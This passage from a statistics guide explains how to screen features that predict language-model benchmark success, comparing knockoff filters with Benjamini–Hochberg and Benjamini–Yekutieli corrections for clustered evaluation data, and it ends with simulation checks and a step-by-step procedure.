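Items with shortcuts are not necessarily easier. Ten models averaged 73% across the benchmarks on items with shortcuts and 77% on the rest. Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking, but removing items with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first.

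The audit's labels could serve as extra columns in the filter's table. For example, Balepur and colleagues checked whether each question appears online. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the models scored 85% on questions found online and 75% on the others. If the table includes this label, the filter can test whether another feature predicts success only because it is common in questions found online. The label itself could be a confounder, since questions on study websites may be easier for reasons unrelated to being online.

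### Whether to screen before intervening

Using the filter first is more worthwhile when runs are expensive. If checking one predictor means editing 50 prompts and running both versions of each ten times, it takes 1,000 runs. Checking all 40 prompt-level predictors in the running example would take 40,000 runs, while checking only the 11 or so selected by the test with one row per prompt would take about 11,000. Filtering first therefore saves about $290 if a run costs one cent, and about $58,000 if each run is a long software task that costs $2. The tester should rerun the original prompts as well as the edited ones, because a predictor may have been selected partly because of chance variation in the first answers to the originals.

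When intervention is cheap, screening features first saves little money and may discard real causes. Ravuru and Srivastava spent about $7 on making and checking the edits for ten patterns. At the same rate, doing this for all 172 patterns would have cost about $120. An experiment can also test features that no filter could select because they never vary in the existing data, such as the labels on the answer options.

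If the tester can set a feature directly, it is better to randomise it from the start. The filter can then analyse many randomised features at once with knockoffs of known distribution. As long as the table leaves out response length and other consequences of those features, a real association is also a causal effect. Changing the topic or the number of steps a problem needs changes the task, so for these features the tester has to rely on the filter, compare environments that differ in the suspected confounder, and record more of what makes a prompt hard.

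## When is a simpler method better, and how can the screen be checked?

A tester who expects only three or four real predictors among 60 will usually do better with an ordinary regression and clustered standard errors than with the knockoff filter. The regression gives each predictor a p-value, and the standard corrections for multiple testing can then select a list of any length. The filter is more useful when many predictors are real, or when the tester wants a flexible model that doesn't produce p-values. With either method, the tester can try the whole screen on simulated results before using it on real ones. The papers cited here do not include the calculations for the running example below.

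### Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m predictors from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, then selects the k predictors with the smallest p-values. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure does the same after dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 4.68 for 60 predictors. Suppose q = 0.2 and the five smallest of 60 p-values are these:

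| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0033 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0067 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.0110 | 0.0100 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0133 | 0.0028 |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.0167 | 0.0036 |

If all the later p-values miss their cutoffs, Benjamini–Hochberg selects four predictors. It selects the third, even though its p-value misses its cutoff, because the fourth p-value meets its cutoff. Benjamini–Yekutieli selects only one predictor. The knockoff filter could not return either list, because at q = 0.2 it selects at least five predictors or none.

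Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate at or below q if the p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Benjamini–Yekutieli keeps it there under any dependence, but Du, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *False Discovery Rate Control Under General Dependence By Symmetrized Data Aggregation*, consider the method too conservative for most practical uses. The Benjamini–Yekutieli cutoff for a single selection here is stricter than Bonferroni's at the 5% level.

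Coefficients from one regression are usually correlated, so the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee does not strictly apply to them. It can fail even for two-sided tests of normally distributed estimates, which is roughly what regression software reports. Statisticians had believed otherwise for about twenty years until Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, presented a counterexample found by GPT-5.6 Pro, in which the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% at a target of 1%. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, then showed that the worst-case rate is at least 12.1% at a target of 10%, and at least 23.1% at a target of 20%.

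These excesses are small compared with the rate of about 60% that row-wise knockoffs gave in the running example, but nobody has proved that larger ones are impossible. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure* (Shang and Guo, 2026) gives an upper limit that does not grow with the number of tests. However, it requires correlations that fade with distance along the list of tests, and text features have no natural order. With only 60 tests, the older Benjamini–Yekutieli limit is probably tighter anyway.

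### Getting p-values from clustered data

Both corrections take the p-values as given, so the tester has to deal with clustering when computing them. The main options differ in what they assume and in how they cope with few clusters:

| Method | Main assumption | What it controls | With few clusters | More prompt-level predictors than clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-robust regression with Benjamini–Hochberg | Independent clusters; tests not too dependent | False discovery rate, approximately | p-values tend to be too small | No |
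| Cluster-robust regression with Benjamini–Yekutieli | Independent clusters | False discovery rate, approximately | Same fault, but stricter cutoffs | No |
| Mixed model with either correction | Equal correlation within every cluster | False discovery rate, approximately | Estimated clustering may be zero | No |
| Shuffling whole clusters | Clusters are interchangeable under the null | Error rate of each test | Still valid, but weak | Only for one predictor at a time |
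| Resampling whole clusters | Many independent clusters | Error rate of each test, approximately | Intervals tend to be too narrow | No |
| Cluster-wise model-X knockoffs | Known distribution of the predictors | False discovery rate | Still valid, but may select nothing | Yes |

For a cluster-robust regression, the tester has to estimate only one clustered standard error per coefficient, whereas whitening the estimates requires all 1,830 variances and covariances. Having fewer quantities to estimate is a considerable advantage with 200 prompts.

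The standard errors can still be too small. If the estimated variances are a fifth too small, as they may be in the running example, a null predictor passes the cutoff of 0.0033 about 0.9% of the time. For prompt-level predictors, an easy remedy is an ordinary regression on the 200 prompt averages, because its t-tests allow for the number of fitted coefficients.

Mandujano Reyes ran into two problems with mixed models, which give each cluster a random shift. In a simulation with weakly clustered right-or-wrong answers, the software estimated the variation between clusters as zero, which reduced the model to an ordinary regression that ignored clustering. In real data, a model with a random shift for each subject but none for each question gave a standard error of 1.57 percentage points for the difference between two language models. Adding a shift for each question reduced the standard error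 to 1.30. The tester has to include every level at which results may be alike, and should be suspicious if the estimated variation between clusters is zero.

### Shuffling or resampling whole clusters

To shuffle whole clusters, the tester repeatedly moves each prompt's ten outcomes together to another prompt and counts how often the association in the shuffled data is as strong as the real one. This preserves the similarity among the ten outcomes without having to model it. But it breaks the link between the outcomes and every prompt-level predictor, so it does not test one predictor while holding the others fixed. If word count matters, sentence count will also have a stronger association with the outcomes in the real data than in the shuffled data, because the two counts are correlated.

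Li, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model*, test one coefficient by shuffling while adjusting for the rest. Their main test needs at least twice as many rows as predictors, so it could use the 200 prompt averages. They prove that a nominal 5% test rejects a true null at most 10% of the time, and that this limit cannot be lowered without further assumptions. In their simulations, the test was too cautious. With 300 rows, 100 predictors and normal data, it rejected true nulls 0.69% of the time.

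The number of shuffles also limits how small a p-value can be. If the tester doubles each p-value to restore the nominal error rate, they need a set of at least 600 shuffles to reach the cutoff of 0.0033. The cyclic test in *An Assumption-Free Exact Test For Fixed-Design Linear Models With Exchangeable Errors* (2019) avoids the doubling and makes weaker assumptions about the errors than fixed-X knockoffs do, but it would need about 18,000 prompts at that cutoff.

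The cluster bootstrap draws 200 prompts with replacement, keeps all ten samples of each, refits the regression and repeats. The spread of the refitted coefficients estimates their standard errors. A typical draw contains only about 127 different prompts, so the method fails well before the prompt-level predictors outnumber the 200 prompts.

### Small evaluations and existing software

All the methods based on large-sample formulas become doubtful when an evaluation is small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and checked how often an interval for a model's accuracy contained the true value. The usual intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

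With clustered questions, the ordinary intervals, Miller's clustered intervals and the bootstrap all had the wrong coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favours that model, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model and its prior distributions. When they changed how they generated the true accuracies, the Bayesian intervals across their tests still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

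Their results concern average accuracy, but there is little reason to expect a regression with dozens of coefficients to do better. With 30 reading passages, clustered p-values are probably too small, and neither Benjamini–Hochberg nor Benjamini–Yekutieli is designed to correct that.

Software now exists for clustered evaluations, but not for screening predictors. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing models, released in July 2026. The library includes a whole-cluster bootstrap, permutation tests, power calculations, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and Holm's method, which limits the chance of any false claim. In the paper's case study, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in a ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. Chandrahas checked the coverage of the bootstrap intervals in 200 simulated trials, too few to distinguish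 92.5% reliably from 95%.

### When knockoffs are worth the trouble

When predictors are correlated in complicated ways, knockoffs have an advantage in error control more than in power, because the filter's guarantee does not depend on how the test results are related. In simulations by Du and colleagues, the filter beat Benjamini–Hochberg in some settings with normal data, but it found fewer real effects as the correlations grew. With heavy-tailed data, Benjamini–Hochberg exceeded its target false discovery rate because its p-values were calculated assuming a normal distribution.

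Knockoffs also let the tester use a random forest, which provides no p-values. Model-X knockoffs require the tester to model how the predictors depend on one another, rather than how the results do, so the choice of method depends partly on which is easier to model. The predictors are clearly easier when the tester has randomised the features.

The filter does badly when few predictors are real, because it has a minimum list size. At q = 0.1, three very strong predictors on their own would produce an empty list, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg would select all three if their p-values were below 0.005. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in High-Dimensional Linear Models* that the filter's estimate of the false share is unstable when the target is low and the counts are small, because it is a ratio of two counts.

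A proposed compromise uses knockoffs to produce p-values. The analyst fits one regression to the originals and knockoffs, then takes the sum and the difference of each pair of coefficients. A knockoff's true coefficient is zero, so both numbers estimate the original's coefficient. In large samples the differences are independent, which makes Benjamini–Hochberg valid for them. Because the differences are noisy, a more powerful version first discards predictors whose sums have p-values above √q, then applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the remaining differences at level √q. With 60 predictors and q = 0.2, a single predictor could be selected if the p-value for its sum were below 0.447 and the p-value for its difference were below 0.0075. The theory assumes a linear model with independent normal errors, so the method would suit the table of prompt averages better than the full table.

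### Simulating results on the real table

Whichever method the tester prefers, its behaviour on this particular table is something the tester can measure:

1. Keep the real predictors and the real clusters.
2. Choose which predictors will matter in the simulation, say ten of the prompt-level ones, and give them effects of a plausible size.
3. Simulate an outcome for each row by adding up these effects, a random shift for each prompt and random noise for each sample. Mark the answer as correct if the total is above a cutoff. Adjust the size of the prompt shifts until the outcomes have the observed intraclass correlation.
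4. Run the whole screen, including the knockoff draw and any tuning, and record what share of the selected predictors is false. Count an empty list as zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several hundred times and average the shares.

The adjustment in step 3 is easy to get wrong because, as Mandujano Reyes notes, right-or-wrong scores have a lower intraclass correlation than the underlying totals. If half the variance of normally distributed totals lies between prompts and half the answers are correct, the scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.33. The running example's correlation of 0.5 requires about 71% of the variance to lie between prompts.

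The tester should also run a version in which no predictor matters. At q = 0.2, valid knockoffs should then select at least one predictor in about 3% of runs, while row-wise knockoffs would do so in more than 90%. Twenty runs are enough to see this difference. When some predictors do matter, estimating the share of selected predictors that are false takes more runs. If that share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs, 500 runs give a standard error of about 0.9 points.

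Valid knockoffs can still give a result slightly above the target, because the model-X guarantee averages over many possible tables of predictors and this check uses only one. A result of 22% at a target of 20% may therefore be harmless, but 60% is not. The check also depends on the simulated dependence being realistic, so it is worth repeating with a higher intraclass correlation, or with shifts shared by prompts from the same template.

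The simulation also measures how many planted predictors each method finds, so the tester can use it to choose between the filter and Benjamini–Hochberg before looking at how the real outcomes relate to any predictor.

### Asking a classifier to spot the knockoffs

The simulation measures the damage but may not show which knockoffs cause it. *When Knockoffs fail* (Blain, Thirion and colleagues, 2024) notes that exchangeability is hard to test in practice, and offers a direct check of the knockoffs based on whether a classifier can detect a swap. Blain and colleagues report that this check detected faulty knockoffs that had greatly increased false positives. They then restored error control on simulated and partly simulated brain-imaging data by building each knockoff from a prediction of its variable based on all the other variables.

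For clustered data, each of the classifier's examples should be a whole prompt. To test word count, the tester picks half the prompts at random and swaps word count with its knockoff in all ten rows of each. The classifier learns from 100 prompts to detect the swap, then guesses which of the other 100 were swapped. If the knockoffs are valid, it can do no better than a coin toss, and it would get 59 or more of the 100 right only 4.4% of the time. *Deep Learning-Based Estimation and Goodness-of-Fit for Large-Scale Confirmatory Item Factor Analysis* (2021) describes the same kind of test for comparing real and simulated questionnaire answers.

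A classifier given one row at a time would miss the fault in row-wise knockoffs, because the tester built them to make a predictor and its knockoff exchangeable within each row. The error is only in how the rows of a prompt relate to one another. Given ten rows of a prompt, the classifier could identify the knockoff of word count every time, because the real word count is the same in every row and the knockoff varies. For answer length with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the best possible classifier would be right for almost four prompts in five.

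Splitting the rows at random between training and testing can make valid knockoffs look invalid. Rows from the same prompt would appear in both sets, so the classifier could memorize which prompts had the exchange and use that to classify the test rows.

A whole prompt has ten rows and 120 columns, or 1,200 numbers, which is a lot for a classifier trained on 100 examples. The tester can instead give the classifier each column's average and spread within the prompt, plus a few correlations. Even a weak classifier is useful, since *Conformal C2ST* (2025) shows how to turn any classifier's scores into valid p-values. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) offers alternatives that need no training, such as checking whether the nearest neighbours of swapped examples also tend to be swapped. These alternatives would also need to treat each whole prompt as one example.

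Testing one predictor at a time is enough, according to a result that Barber and colleagues use. That still means 60 tests, about three of which would fail by chance at the 5% level. A pass is also weak evidence, because a test on 100 prompts would fail to detect a true classifier accuracy of 55% about three times in four. The test does not use outcomes, so the tester can add prompts that no model has answered, at least for checking the prompt-level predictors.

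### Repeating the knockoff draw

Derandomization makes the result steadier by combining the lists of selected predictors from many knockoff draws. In the version by Ren and colleagues, each predictor's selection frequency approaches a value that depends only on the data as the number of draws grows.

Their guarantees limit the number of false selections, not the false discovery rate. To control that rate, the analyst can average the e-values used earlier to combine lists, as *Derandomized Truncated D-vine Copula Knockoffs with e-values* (2024) does. *False Discovery Proportion control for aggregated Knockoffs*, by Blain, Thirion and colleagues, combines draws to limit the share of selections that are false, not only the average of that share.

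Redrawing the knockoffs doesn't help if every draw has the same fault. A null prompt length still has some chance association with difficulty in the 200 prompts, and redrawing doesn't change it. In about 40% of datasets from the running example, that association would be stronger than that of more than 95% of the row-wise knockoffs, compared with 5% of datasets if the knockoffs were valid. Repeating the draw would therefore make a false discovery look dependable, which may partly explain why derandomization did so badly when Bacci and colleagues tested all the predictors together.

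### The order of steps for the running example

1. Name the top-level cluster. If the 200 prompts are unrelated, it is the prompt. If they came from 20 templates, it is the template, and 20 clusters are too few to screen 40 prompt-level predictors.
2. Choose the columns. Keep only one of any near-duplicate pair, such as word count and character count. Leave out answer length if the aim is to learn what a prompt or setting does. Note whether each remaining column is constant within prompts, varies within them or comes from a random number generator.
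3. Write down the target rate, the importance measure, the number of knockoff draws and the rule for combining lists.
4. Build a table of 200 prompt averages for the prompt-level predictors and a table of 2,000 rows for the others. Rerun the random number generator to make knockoffs of temperature. If answer length stays in, centre it within prompts and make knockoffs that also sum to zero in each prompt.
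5. Run the classifier test on whole prompts and rebuild any knockoffs that clearly fail.
6. Compute the intraclass correlation of the outcomes and run the simulation, both for the filter and for a regression with Benjamini–Hochberg. Among the methods that stay near the target, choose the one that finds more of the planted predictors.
7. Apply the chosen method to the real outcomes, and do not switch to another because the list is short or empty.
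8. Report the number of prompts as well as the number of answers, the intraclass correlation, the target rate, the false share in the simulation and the list for each level, including an empty one. For each selected predictor, give its selection frequency if there were several draws, and say whether the tester set it at random or only observed it.
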